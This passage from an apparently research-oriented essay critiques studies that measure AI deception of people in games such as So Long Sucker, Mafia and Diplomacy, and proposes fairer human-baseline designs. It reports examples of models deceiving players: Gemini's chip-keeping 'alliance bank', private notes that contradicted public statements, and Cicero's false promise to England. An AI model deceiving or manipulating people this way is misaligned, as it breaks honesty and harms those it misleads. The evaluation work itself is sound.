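Gemini clearly did better in longer games, whichever figure is right. The write-ups attribute this to manipulation that builds up over time. Their main example is an "alliance bank", in which Gemini offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping, promised to return them, and later announced that the bank was closed. That promise was a lie if Gemini already intended to keep the chips, although the developer says that Gemini "never technically lied". Models could also write private notes, which contradicted their public statements in 107 cases.

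None of this establishes that players won through deceit. Longer games also reward keeping track of the board, and lout332 agreed with a commenter that Kimi K2 struggled to do so. Gemini may have won largely because it knew where the chips were. That possibility also casts doubt on the first write-up's count of 237 "gaslighting phrases", which includes every time Gemini used "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" or "you're hallucinating". The last phrase would be accurate if the opponent was in fact hallucinating.

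In the 16 games among copies of Gemini, the players never mentioned an alliance bank and talked about fair turn-taking 377 times. The developer concluded that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. That may be true, but four copies of one model are also likely to propose and accept the same plan even if none of them assesses the others' strength.

### One person against three models

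From 19 January to 19 February 2026, members of the public played on the website against three models at a time. They completed 605 games and won 535 of them (88.4%), compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equally skilled. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of the time. The second write-up concludes that AI deception works on other AI models but fails on people.

Dividing share of wins by share of seats shows roughly how large the human lead was, with equal players scoring 1. People filled 25% of the seats and won 88.4% of the games, a ratio of 3.5, close to the maximum of 4 for a player with one seat in four. The models filled the other 75% of the seats and won 11.6% of the games, a ratio of 0.15.

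But the ratio measures success at the whole game. It would be just as high if the models made poor moves and nobody believed or even read any messages. Some early visitors described games like this on Hacker News. One won without talking to the models, except to ask about the rules, and another said that the models announced captures and then failed to make them. Visitors also reported bugs, including a donation screen that blocked the game until the developer fixed it. These reports don't show how common the problems were. It would be better to compare the 507 people who used the chat with the 100 or so who finished a game without it. If those who didn't chat won just as often, talk probably didn't decide the games.

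The fall in Gemini's win rate from 70% to 3.7% is also less revealing than it looks. People won 88.4% of games, which left 11.6% for the three models, or an average of 3.9% each. Gemini therefore did about as well as the average model, and any model that had dominated the earlier games would have seen a similar drop. Its alliance bank was mentioned only seven times in 607 games, which is too few to tell whether people would fall for it.

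The second write-up offers another explanation that has little to do with deception, which is that the models fought each other. When a model captured a pile and had to remove a chip, it chose another model's chip 86% of the time and the person's 14%. Each model faced two other models and one person, so random choices would have hit models about 67% of the time. The real benchmark is probably lower, because a model was usually the first player out. A model left facing one other model and one person would hit the other model only half the time at random. Measured against a lower benchmark, the models spared people by an even wider margin.

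However, a player can only remove a colour that is in the captured pile. If people kept their chips out of danger, the models had few chances to remove them. A fair benchmark would therefore have to account for which colours were available at each capture. It still would not explain why the models attacked each other. People may have persuaded them to, perhaps through manipulation, or the models may have done it unprompted.

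The study most needs a strong model in the human seat. O'Neill and colleagues ran this test with their Risk-like game. First, 40 people from their university played 82 games, each with one person against three models, and the people won 41.5%. Models then took the human seat from the same 82 starting positions. A mix of models won only 22.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, slightly more than the people. A strong model might also have done about as well as people in So Long Sucker against the same three opponents. Without that test, the 88.4% could mostly reflect how weak those opponents were.

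### Which model teams were hardest to beat

The second write-up also claims that mixed teams of models are harder for people to beat than three copies of one model. It reports these results (the numbers of wins follow from the percentages):

| Team of models | Games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen3 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Three Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 9 | 69.2% |
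| Kimi K2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 90 | 76 | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS, Kimi K2 | 226 | 198 | 87.6% |
| Three Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| Three Kimi K2 | 207 | 192 | 92.8% |

The claim depends heavily on the 60% in the first row, which comes from five games. Against a team of average strength, people would win three or fewer games out of five about one time in nine, so this could easily be luck. The second-hardest team was three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better than both mixed teams that played a substantial number of games.

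Pooling the rows doesn't support the claim either. People won 86% of games against mixed teams and 91% against single-model teams, but the second figure comes mostly from Kimi K2. Against the two Gemini-only teams together, people won 31 of 38 games, or 82%. The data fit the simpler explanation that Kimi K2 was a weak player and a team of three Kimi K2 players was even weaker.

The same imbalance undermines the advice that a model should avoid attention. The developer notes that people aimed 51.1% of their removals at Kimi K2 and only 3.9% at Qwen3, which had the best win rate of the models compared in the write-up (9.4%, or roughly nine wins). But Kimi K2 filled between 52% and 58% of all the model seats, depending on who played in the 39 games missing from the table, so people targeted it about as often as would be expected from its share of seats. Qwen3 filled less than 6% of the seats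 in the listed games, which largely explains why people rarely targeted it.

### Games that people abandoned

People took at least one turn in 3,505 games but abandoned 2,900 of them, so the 88.4% human win rate covers only the remaining 605. If losing players tended to leave, that rate would be too high. Across all 3,505 games, the rate could range from 15% (535 wins), if people would have lost every abandoned game, to 98%, if they would have won them all.

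The developer replies that the person was already out in only 20 of the abandoned games, or 0.7%. This rules out one possible bias, since counting those 20 games as losses would lower the human win rate only from 88.4% to 85.6%. But people can see that they are losing long before they are out. In 98.1% of the abandoned games, no player had gone out yet, so the figures give almost no indication of who was ahead. The number of chips each player held at the end would be more informative.

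Still, the 15% is hard to believe. About 2,390 of the 2,900 games ended before turn 20, when many players had probably got bored, failed to understand the rules or run into a bug. For people to do no better than chance overall, they would have had to win fewer than 12% of the abandoned games, less than half the rate of an equal player. It is therefore fairly safe to say that people did better than chance against these models, but not how much better. If the people who left would have won 25% of their games, the overall rate would be 36%. If they would have won half, it would be 57%.

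### A fuller seating plan

The public games all had one person and three models. A fuller study would run every mix from four people to four models and rotate the players through the seats. There are 16 ways to assign people and models to four seats: one with no models, four with one, six with two, four with three and one with four. The study should also rotate who moves first. If it uses several models, it should balance their opponents as Casey and colleagues did, so that one combination doesn't appear in 226 games and another in five.

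Comparing the mixes requires more than the ratio of win share to seat share, because the ratio changes with the mix even when nobody's skill does. O'Neill and colleagues ranked players with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player a strength *s*. Its formula for the chance that player *i* wins is

P(*i* wins) = *s*ᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all players at the table).

If a model in the public games has a strength of 1, a person needs a strength of about 23 to win 88.4% of games against three of them. The formula then predicts the following results for the other mixes.

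| Seats | Human win share | Human seat share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 3 models | 88.4% | 25% | 3.5 |
| 2 people, 2 models | 95.8% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 3 people, 1 model | 98.6% | 75% | 1.3 |

The person is equally strong in all three rows, yet the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.3. A researcher should therefore compare the observed wins with these predictions. If one strength for people and one for models predict the wins in every mix, the players' overall ability explains the results well enough. If they don't, how people and models treat each other probably matters too.

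Games with three people and one model would be especially useful because the model would have no other models to fight. The formula predicts it would win only 1.4% of them. If it won 15% instead, infighting would be a good explanation for much of the models' poor record in the public games. If it still won almost none, infighting could not be the main reason.

These games also use the substitution design, so the natural comparison is a table of four people. The four players' win rates average 25% whatever their skill, so all-human games cannot supply a useful win rate for comparison. Researchers could instead measure how often one person talks another into handing over a move or a chip, and how often the promise made in return turns out to be false, then measure the same things for the model in the fourth seat.

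## Recruiting the human players and setting equal conditions

Whether a model deceives better than people depends on which people the researchers recruited. In the last of the Blotto tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the average person but much worse than the human winner, so either side could truthfully be reported as the better player.

### Crowd workers, hobbyists and experts

Crowd workers take short paid tasks through sites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They probably resemble the general public, whom a manipulative chatbot would talk to, more than keen players do. But many will never have played the game, and beginners still learning the rules have little attention to spare for lying. Hobbyists know the rules and have practised against each other, though members of the same forum may recognise each other's style of play. Experts can show whether a model surpasses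 the best human deceivers, but they are scarce, and a model that loses to them may still fool most people.

When a model replaces one player in an otherwise human game, the people it tries to manipulate and the human players it is compared with come from the same population. Experts lie better than beginners and are probably harder to fool, so recruiting experts instead of beginners could raise or lower the difference *D*. To separate the two effects, researchers could place a beginner, an expert and a model, one at a time, in comparable groups of beginners, and then in comparable groups of experts.

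Even within one pool, people respond differently to the same words. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025), 117 Prolific workers judged items from nine AI benchmarks. One benchmark labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but the workers rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. If people disagree this much about the tone of one sentence, a lie that convinces one crowd worker may well put off another. A study therefore needs many different targets, and more games with the same few can't replace them.

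### The average player or the best one

Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the model with the average player or the best one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well models design machine-learning experiments, uses the best. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. At least two experts then attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

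The models' scores, by contrast, were averages over six runs per task. This favours the people, which makes it more impressive that Claude Opus 5.5 still came out ahead. It matched the expert baseline's scores with an estimated 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Paid preparation would work just as well for games. Researchers could pay players to read the rules and a strategy guide and to play a few practice games. Using the best attempt as the baseline would work badly, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks with little noise in the scoring, whereas winning at Mafia depends heavily on roles, partners and luck. Suppose 20 players, who each win half their games in the long run, play ten games each. The best record among them will average about 7.9 wins. A researcher who treated that player as the best human would set the baseline at 79% when it should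 be 50%. Picking experts by their earlier results would be safer, as would identifying the best players in one half of the tournament and measuring them in the other half.

### Pay, practice, language and fatigue

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied how well people answer exam questions with a chatbot's help. They first ran a pilot with 100 workers who received a flat $5, then another with 60 workers who also earned $0.10 per correct answer. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 combinations of maths dataset, model and type of answer, but the overall gain was only about 3 percentage points.

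This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If the bonus made no difference and the combinations were independent, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur about 5% of the time. But the combinations weren't independent, since the same workers contributed to several of them, and nobody randomly assigned workers between the two pilots.

Pay could matter more in games. A Diplomacy player has to keep up separate conversations with as many as six others, and a bored player will write fewer messages and probably tell less careful lies. A prize for the sole winner also encourages late betrayal, while a payment for every survivor encourages players to stick with their allies. Exam questions don't involve alliances, so ChatBench cannot show how large this effect would be. The model's prompt should describe the same prize rule the people are given, or the two sides will be pursuing different goals.

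Bonuses also give people a reason to cheat. Chang and colleagues had workers promise repeatedly not to use outside tools, disabled copying of the question text, and checked that accuracy had not risen implausibly. Tournament organisers need similar precautions, because if players had a chatbot draft their lies, the human baseline would measure people with AI help.

Practice affects both how well people use the software and how well they play. In *TasteVal*, an automated monitor sent back experiment plans that broke the rules or left out necessary details. It rejected 5.6 plans per run from the experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejections were for missing detail, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not take them as clear evidence that the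 setup held people back. In Diplomacy, though, a badly written order can waste a turn, so each player should have at least one full practice game that doesn't count.

People also learn from playing against machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who was involved in developing Cicero, on his games against Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus used strategies that experienced players usually avoid. Zijlstra adopted some of them and says they helped him match its performance for a long time in one tournament. The human baseline can therefore rise during a study, while a model that starts every game afresh does not improve. Researchers should randomise the order in which people meet human and model opponents, and report first games separately from later ones.

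Researchers can easily overlook differences in players' first language. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) reports 21 games of Mafia in which 64 people played alongside one agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. All the people were fluent in English, but for some it was a second language. Such players may type more slowly or miss an insinuation, which would make them weaker deceivers and could make them either easier or harder to deceive. Playing in their first language would help them but might weaken the model, since models learn mostly from English text. A mixed group suits a study of English-language chat among people from many countries. In other studies, researchers should at least record each player's first language so that they can compare native speakers with the model separately.

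Long games tire people. The Diplomacy study of Cicero took 24 games and 200 hours, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). That is more than eight hours per game, though this could be either the length of play or the players' combined time. After hours of negotiating, a person may stop checking whether an ally's story is consistent, and a model doesn't tire in that way. Breaks and shorter games make sense if the study measures players at their best. If the concern is a chatbot that can wear people down over weeks, fatigue is part of what the researchers want to measure.

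### What to report about the players

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also covers participants' results, time limits and motivation. Its requirements for a human baseline apply to a tournament roughly as follows.

| Required of a human baseline | Equivalent in a tournament |
|---|---|
| Number of participants and their qualifications | Number of different people, as well as seats filled; experience of the game; first language |
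| Recruitment, and any likely bias in it | Where players came from and whether they knew each other |
| Performance statistics with a measure of uncertainty | Results for each role, with the spread between players |
| Differences from the AI test | Differences in instructions, practice, chat window and notes |
| Time allowed and resources available | Length of turns and sessions, breaks, access to strategy guides or chatbots |
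| Motivation, and time actually spent | Pay, prize rule, turns missed |
| Problems during the test | Disconnections, abandoned games, collusion outside the game |

The number of different people matters because players often return. In *Time to Talk*, 64 people played an average of 2.25 games each, filling 144 seats. Treating these as 144 separate people would make the results look more precise than they were.

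Developers often leave out such details even in high-stakes tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all of them.

### Performance and competence

Suppose a model playing So Long Sucker makes a clever false promise in return for a chip that the other player no longer has. The model performs badly as a liar, but only because it has lost track of the board. In a 2020 paper that Ying and colleagues summarise, Chaz Firestone distinguished performance, which is what people or machines do in a test, from competence, the underlying ability. Performance may not reflect competence when researchers administer a task differently to people and machines. Ying and colleagues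 also cite Hu and Frank (2024), who showed that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model is able to do.

Differences in instructions and practice can have the same effect. People in an experiment usually get a tutorial, a practice round and a chance to ask what a rule means. A model that gets only one paragraph of rules takes a harder test and may lose because it had no tutorial. Ying and colleagues credit Lampinen (2024) with showing the importance of carefully matching conditions in such comparisons. In a tournament, the model should get the tutorial text and the transcripts of its own practice games. If people get to see how their practice games turned out, the transcripts should include the final roles or orders.

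Researchers can control the information they give to human and AI players, but matching it won't make the players' backgrounds equal. A model may have been trained on hundreds of strategy guides before the study, and a hobbyist may have played for ten years. This background is part of what each side brings to the game, and researchers can describe it without trying to remove it.

The instructions should give humans and models the same information, but not necessarily in the same words. People skim long instructions, and a model can react strongly to a single sentence, such as the one that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from deceiving in Four Bridges. It seems best to test each version on the players it is meant for, check that both groups can answer questions about the rules, and publish both versions.

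### Messages, speed and memory

People and models also differ in how they use the chat. A researcher can remove a difference, for example with a word limit, or leave it in as part of the model's skill. To test whether a model chooses better lies than a person, the researcher should remove advantages unrelated to that choice, such as speed and stamina. Those advantages should stay if the aim is to measure how much influence the model would have in an ordinary chat room.

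The agent in *Time to Talk* sent about as many messages per day of play as a person did (4.3 compared with 4.5), but its messages were about two and a half times as long. Equalising only the number of messages would still let the model write more than twice as much. A word limit fixes this, but it may take away something the model is good at, such as giving a detailed and consistent false account. More text is not always an advantage, since Eckhaus and colleagues found that the players who sent the most messages were especially likely to be voted out.

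Another option is to leave the chat unrestricted and correct for length afterwards. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, which compared the language of wolves and villagers in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by models. Their statistical model estimates how a message's score varies with its length and removes that part from the comparison. This works well for comparing word choice, but it can remove too much when comparing success at deception. If long messages persuade people, the correction removes part of the effect that the study set out to measure. A cleaner design is to set a word limit in a random half of the games. The difference between the halves shows how much of the model's success depends on writing more.

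**Typing speed.** Eckhaus and colleagues delayed each of their agent's messages by one second per word to imitate a person typing. Without a delay, a model could reply to an accusation before anyone else had read it, or in Diplomacy write to all six opponents while a person is still writing to the first. The delay removes this advantage and makes the agent harder to recognise. However, the agent doesn't reconsider its message while it waits, so the message may be out of date when it appears, whereas a person can stop halfway and start again. A game with private messages could instead deliver them all at fixed times and give everyone long enough to write. A study of real chat rooms should still let the model reply at full speed, since nobody there will slow it down.

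**Turn-taking or free chat.** Many programs for model-only games have players speak in a fixed order, which is simple and stops one player from dominating the conversation. But then nobody can gain by staying quiet or by jumping in at the right moment. In free chat, a model needs a way to decide when to talk. The agent in *Time to Talk* used one prompt to decide whether to speak and another to write the message. The first prompt encouraged it to speak up if it had sent less than its share of the messages and to listen otherwise, so part of its human-like timing came from its designers.

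The format can also change how easy deceivers are to catch. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao with Mafia games played only by models. In each of nine set-ups with 8 to 46 players, players who all made their statements at the same time identified the hidden adversaries better than players who could not talk. Speaking in turn removed most of this benefit. Results from models that take turns and people who chat freely are therefore hard to compare, even if both groups use the same voting rules. Free chat seems the better choice for a human comparison because people normally talk that way online, and forcing them to take turns would weaken the baseline, but the model then needs a well-made program for timing its messages.

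**Memory of earlier talk.** A model can have every earlier message in front of it, while a person may forget what an ally promised two hours ago. A searchable log largely removes this difference, and most online chats have one anyway. Withholding the log in a text game would handicap people for no good reason. A study of spoken conversation could reasonably withhold it, because forgetting is arguably a real human weakness that a good manipulator would exploit.

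Across games, people have the advantage because they remember their opponents, while a model usually retains nothing from earlier games. Researchers could let the model keep notes between games, but this might not help. Huang and Xiao found that groups of models with sixty generations of their own strategy notes scored lower than groups with none. Wiping the model's memory while people keep theirs is acceptable if the study reports it. Giving players new names for every game, as Eckhaus and colleagues did, makes it harder for people to carry grudges into later games.

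Many agents write out their reasoning privately before they speak. Banning this for fairness would be a mistake, because people can think silently too. A ban would also greatly affect the comparison. In the Risk-like game, O'Neill and colleagues estimated that people were about as strong as Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, but stronger than the same model without it. The fair equivalent for people is an optional notepad. Requiring written plans would give researchers useful data on who meant to deceive, but it might also make people plan more carefully than they normally would.

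### Setting up the model

The Grok result shows why a report should describe the model as carefully as it describes the people. STREAM requires developers to state the exact version they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to get the best performance, including the prompts, the tools and any limits on computing. A tournament report should also give the dates of the games, since a company can change a model without changing its name. It should describe the program that turns the model's text into moves too, because a fault in that program can look like bad play.

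In *TasteVal*, the same model scored below, about level with or above human experts depending on its settings. Relative to an expert baseline of 1, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 on low effort, 0.97 on medium and 1.29 on maximum. With a program that made it keep thinking while its experiments ran, it scored 2.11. The uncertainty is large, and the four scores may not cover the same set of tasks. In a direct comparison, the score with the program was 1.38 times the score on the maximum setting, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) included no improvement.

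A weak setup gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model with a careless prompt deceives 60% of its targets, it can deceive about that many (allowing for chance), and perhaps many more with a better prompt. Although a win under these conditions is still evidence of the model's ability, a loss could be due to either the model or the setup. The models' losses to people in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* are therefore weak evidence of how well the models could have played with more help tracking the board.

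Poor preparation also lowers people's scores, so the gap between two poorly prepared sides could be larger or smaller than the gap between well-prepared ones. Suppose a model deceives 60% of targets but would deceive 70% with a better prompt, while untrained people deceive 55% and trained people 68%. Preparing both sides well would then shrink the gap from 5 percentage points to 2.

| | Untrained people | Trained people |
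|---|---|---|
| Model with careless prompt | +5 points | −8 points |
| Model with better prompt | +15 points | +2 points |

The model's lead ranges from 15 points to minus 8, depending on who got the extra preparation. A researcher who spends a month improving the prompt and ten minutes training the people will get a result near the bottom left corner.

Researchers can keep this in check by reporting the hours and money spent on each side. In *TasteVal*, a human run cost $9,123 on average and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the models might have done much better with a budget as large as the experts'. Whatever the budget, researchers should improve the prompt on practice games and then not change it. Trying 30 prompts in the tournament itself and reporting the best one would reward luck, just as choosing the best of 20 players does.

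The rule for scoring refusals should be set in advance. Two of the models in *TasteVal* refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data. The models' scores barely changed when everyone, including the experts, was scored on the other seven tasks. Refusals are harder to handle in a game about deceit. If a model declines to play the mafia, leaving the game out makes sense for measuring how well the model lies when it does lie, while counting the game as a loss makes sense for measuring what would happen if someone asked it to deceive people in practice. The two figures can differ greatly, especially if the model refuses only when the lie would be hard to make convincing or the theme is sinister. It is best to publish both, along with the number of refusals and any attempts to overcome them. STREAM also requires reporting such attempts.

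### How recent the tested models are

No published tournament appears to have matched people against a model released in the second half of 2026. The strongest models in O'Neill and colleagues' comparison, published in April, included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.2, and people performed about as well as both. Casey and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, but without human players. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports experiments with GPT-6-Luna in Diplomacy, where every opponent was DipNet, an older program that doesn't send messages.

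Comparisons with people can go out of date within months. On *TasteVal*, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 0.28 against the experts, while Opus 5.5 scored 2.30. Designing experiments is a different skill from deceiving people, and the two may not improve together. Still, a human lead over the models of early 2026 may no longer hold. *TasteVal* also shows that a careful human baseline for current models is feasible, although its experts worked alone and a tournament has to bring several people together at once.

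### What players know about the machine

Researchers can hide that a machine is playing, say that some players may be machines, or identify the machine. Rahimirad and colleagues told nobody in their Avalon games that AI was involved. Eckhaus and colleagues told players that one of them was an AI but not which one. In Xu and colleagues' Werewolf games, the players knew which player was the AI.

Hiding the machine's identity lets researchers measure how well its lies work on people who think it is human, as they might with a covert account on social media. It also gives the cleanest comparison with a human deceiver, because the targets start with the same expectations of both. But it raises a problem of consent, because people who agree to be lied to in a game have not agreed to be the targets of a machine that researchers are testing. An ethics board may still allow it if the risk is small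 and the study could not work otherwise. The board would normally expect the researchers to explain everything afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Players are no longer unsuspecting after that explanation, so each person can take part only once. In a small community such as a Diplomacy forum, players may tell others about the machine before the study is over.

Telling players that machines may be present largely solves the consent problem, but it also gives them a second task, identifying the machine. In *Time to Talk*, people correctly identified the agent in 59.6% of their guesses. The paper presents this as a sign that they struggled to detect it, but with about eight players per game, random guessing would be right only about 15% of the time. A player who thinks they have found the machine may distrust everything it says, so the result reflects both the model's skill at lying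 and its skill at passing for a person. Players can also suspect people who write stiffly, which would lower the human baseline.

Researchers can reduce this problem by telling every player that any game may include an AI, then choosing at random which games do. The notice is true even for players in all-human games, and human and AI deceivers face the same level of suspicion. This seems the best default for a comparison. Announcing that every game includes one AI is worse, because it would be false in the all-human games that researchers need as a baseline.

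Telling players which participant is the machine shows how well it influences people who know they are dealing with an AI, as chatbot users normally do. Its score then also reflects how people feel about machines in general. Some may trust it more because they expect it to be neutral, and others may gang up on it. *RogueAI* (2026) makes detecting the machine's deceit the whole game, with a person questioning two AI agents to reach a verdict. That suits a study of whether people can catch a lying AI, but it provides no human deceivers to compare the AI with. To measure the effect of the label itself, researchers could identify the machine in a random half of its games and give only the general notice in the rest.

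The model also needs to be told who it is playing against, since it may behave differently towards people and towards other programs. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes experiments in which models from six families received one of four messages: that the other players were all AI, all people, or a mixture, or that nobody could tell which they were. In a human tournament, the simplest approach is to give the model the same information about the other players as the people have, and to report the exact wording.

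Players need to agree to have their messages recorded, whatever they know about the machine. All the players in *Time to Talk* consented to take part and to have their data collected anonymously. Chang and colleagues had their study reviewed by an ethics board, replaced workers' identifiers with random codes, and searched the conversations for personal details before publishing them. This care matters even more in a game of deceit, because a published transcript may show a player lying fluently to people they know. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general reporting scheme for AI tests, includes ethics, oversight and safeguards for human subjects among the things evaluators should report.

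## Measuring manipulation separately from winning

A Diplomacy player can win with convincing lies or with well-placed armies, and the final score doesn't show which. Researchers have tried hardest to separate lying from tactics with Cicero, a Diplomacy AI that Meta released in 2022. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so its results are a poor guide to what today's models can do. But the methods researchers developed for it work for any model that plays against people.

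### Cicero's record against people

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta did not tell them that a program was playing. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

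"More than double" slightly overstates Cicero's performance. The scores of Cicero and its six opponents add up to about 100% (25.8 + 6 × 12.4 ≈ 100), so every point Cicero won also lowered its opponents' average. An equal share would have been 14.3%, and Cicero took about 1.8 times that.

A strategic module and a language model both contributed to this score. The strategic module predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's moves. It then gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and the language model writes a matching message. Cicero recomputes its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its own moves from the latest intent when the turn ends.

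People disagreed about why Cicero won. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Diplomacy AI*, argued that the format helped it, because games ended in 1908 and many people don't plan for that until late. He also called talking a lot the core skill of online Diplomacy, and Meta reported that Cicero sent an average of 130 messages per game. A Cicero developer replied in the comments on Zvi's blog that the early finish had hurt the bot. The developer also said that expert players thought its tactics extremely strong but saw room for improvement in its dialogue. A developer has little reason to play down the dialogue, so this is fairly good evidence that Cicero won mainly through its moves.

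The author also mentioned that Diplodocus, the related program that plays without messages, came first in a 200-game tournament, although players knew that each game included a bot. Good tactics are evidently enough to win when nobody can talk. If the others can talk, they may gang up on a silent player, so the tournament does not show how much Cicero gained by talking.

### Whether Cicero deceived deliberately

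Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Its developers taught it to link messages to moves using games in which players appeared to be telling the truth, and had it write messages that matched its current plan. The forum post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the developer Mike Lewis as saying Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", though its plans sometimes changed. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* called it almost entirely honest.

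Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and came to the opposite conclusion. Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany first. Elsewhere, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

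The promise to England was deceptive by any behavioural definition, since Cicero had already agreed to do the opposite. It is less clear that Cicero planned the deception. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn, and that its intents for later turns came from a model that imitates people. A promise to defend England later could therefore be a copy of what people usually say in that position, made without any plan to deceive.

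On the other hand, one of Cicero's filters estimated how each draft message would affect the other players' moves, and discarded drafts that made Cicero worse off. The developers added it so that Cicero wouldn't warn its victims. Such a filter selects messages for their effect on other players, and tends to drop candid ones and keep reassuring ones. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, so honest components can combine into a deceptive one. This seems right, so Lewis's description of the design can be accurate even if Cicero deceives people.

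Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often, or whether it did so more than human players do. A log of Cicero's intents would be more informative than further quotations. If Cicero promised a move that was not in its intent when it sent the message, the promise was false from the start. If the move was in the intent and later disappeared, Cicero changed its plan, and researchers would still need to check whether it told the other player. They could make the same comparison for people by saving the orders each player had drafted when sending a message.

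### Comparing plans, messages and orders

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games in which people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The human players knew bots would be present. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn, so the study's 200 hours are the human players' combined time.

Cicero won 20 of the games, but its copies held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 if they had been only as skilled as the people. Cicero still had a clear lead per seat, winning 20% of the time against 6% for people. The lead depended on the country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0. As Italy, which requires careful coordination of armies and fleets, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

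The researchers recorded what each player planned before negotiating so they could measure persuasion and broken promises separately from these wins. People entered their planned moves at the start of every turn, and the software logged Cicero's intents. The players then negotiated as usual.

Next, a parser extracted the moves that players promised or suggested by translating each message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. This is difficult because Diplomacy players leave much unsaid. For example, "I will support you there" makes sense only to someone who can see the map and the earlier messages. The researchers collected 8,878 hand-annotated pieces of chat from earlier games to train and test the parser. Half contained no move, and only 598 specified a move completely. The trained parser scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators,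 up from 22.8 before it was trained on Diplomacy chat.

Finally, the software compared the extracted moves with the orders that players submitted. Let *m* be a move that player *i* mentions in a message to player *j*. Let *P*ⱼ be the set of moves that *j* planned before talking, and let *F*ᵢ and *F*ⱼ be the two players' final orders. If *i* promises to make the move *m*, then

broken commitment = 1 if *m* ∉ *F*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

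If *i* suggests that *j* make the move *m*, then

persuasion = 1 if *m* ∈ *F*ⱼ and *m* ∉ *P*ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

The symbol ∉ means "is not in", so a suggestion counts as persuasion only if the recipient orders the move and had not already planned it.

In the earlier example, Germany accepts England's offer to support a German move to Sweden, so the move is both England's suggestion and Germany's promise. The two scores then depend on what Germany had planned and what it orders.

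| Germany's plan before talking | Germany's final order | England's persuasion | Germany's broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | 1 | 0 |
| North Sea | Norway (attacking England) | 0 | 1 |
| North Sea | North Sea | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, England gets credit even if Germany went to Sweden for its own reasons, such as news from Russia. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by counting the times players switch to moves that nobody suggested. In the bottom row, England gets no credit because Germany was already planning to go to Sweden, although the promise of support may have kept Germany from changing its mind.

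The persuasion score counts honest and dishonest persuasion alike. Suppose Germany sails to Sweden because England promised support, and England then orders its fleet elsewhere. England has both persuaded Germany and broken a commitment to it. Wongkamjan and colleagues report the rates of persuasion and broken commitments separately. Counting the exchanges in which both happen would better measure manipulation, and checking whether England already had other plans when it made the promise would improve the measure further.

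### How people and Cicero compared

The researchers calculated both rates for each combination of sender and recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5% of messages) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (about 0.6%) | 7.0% |

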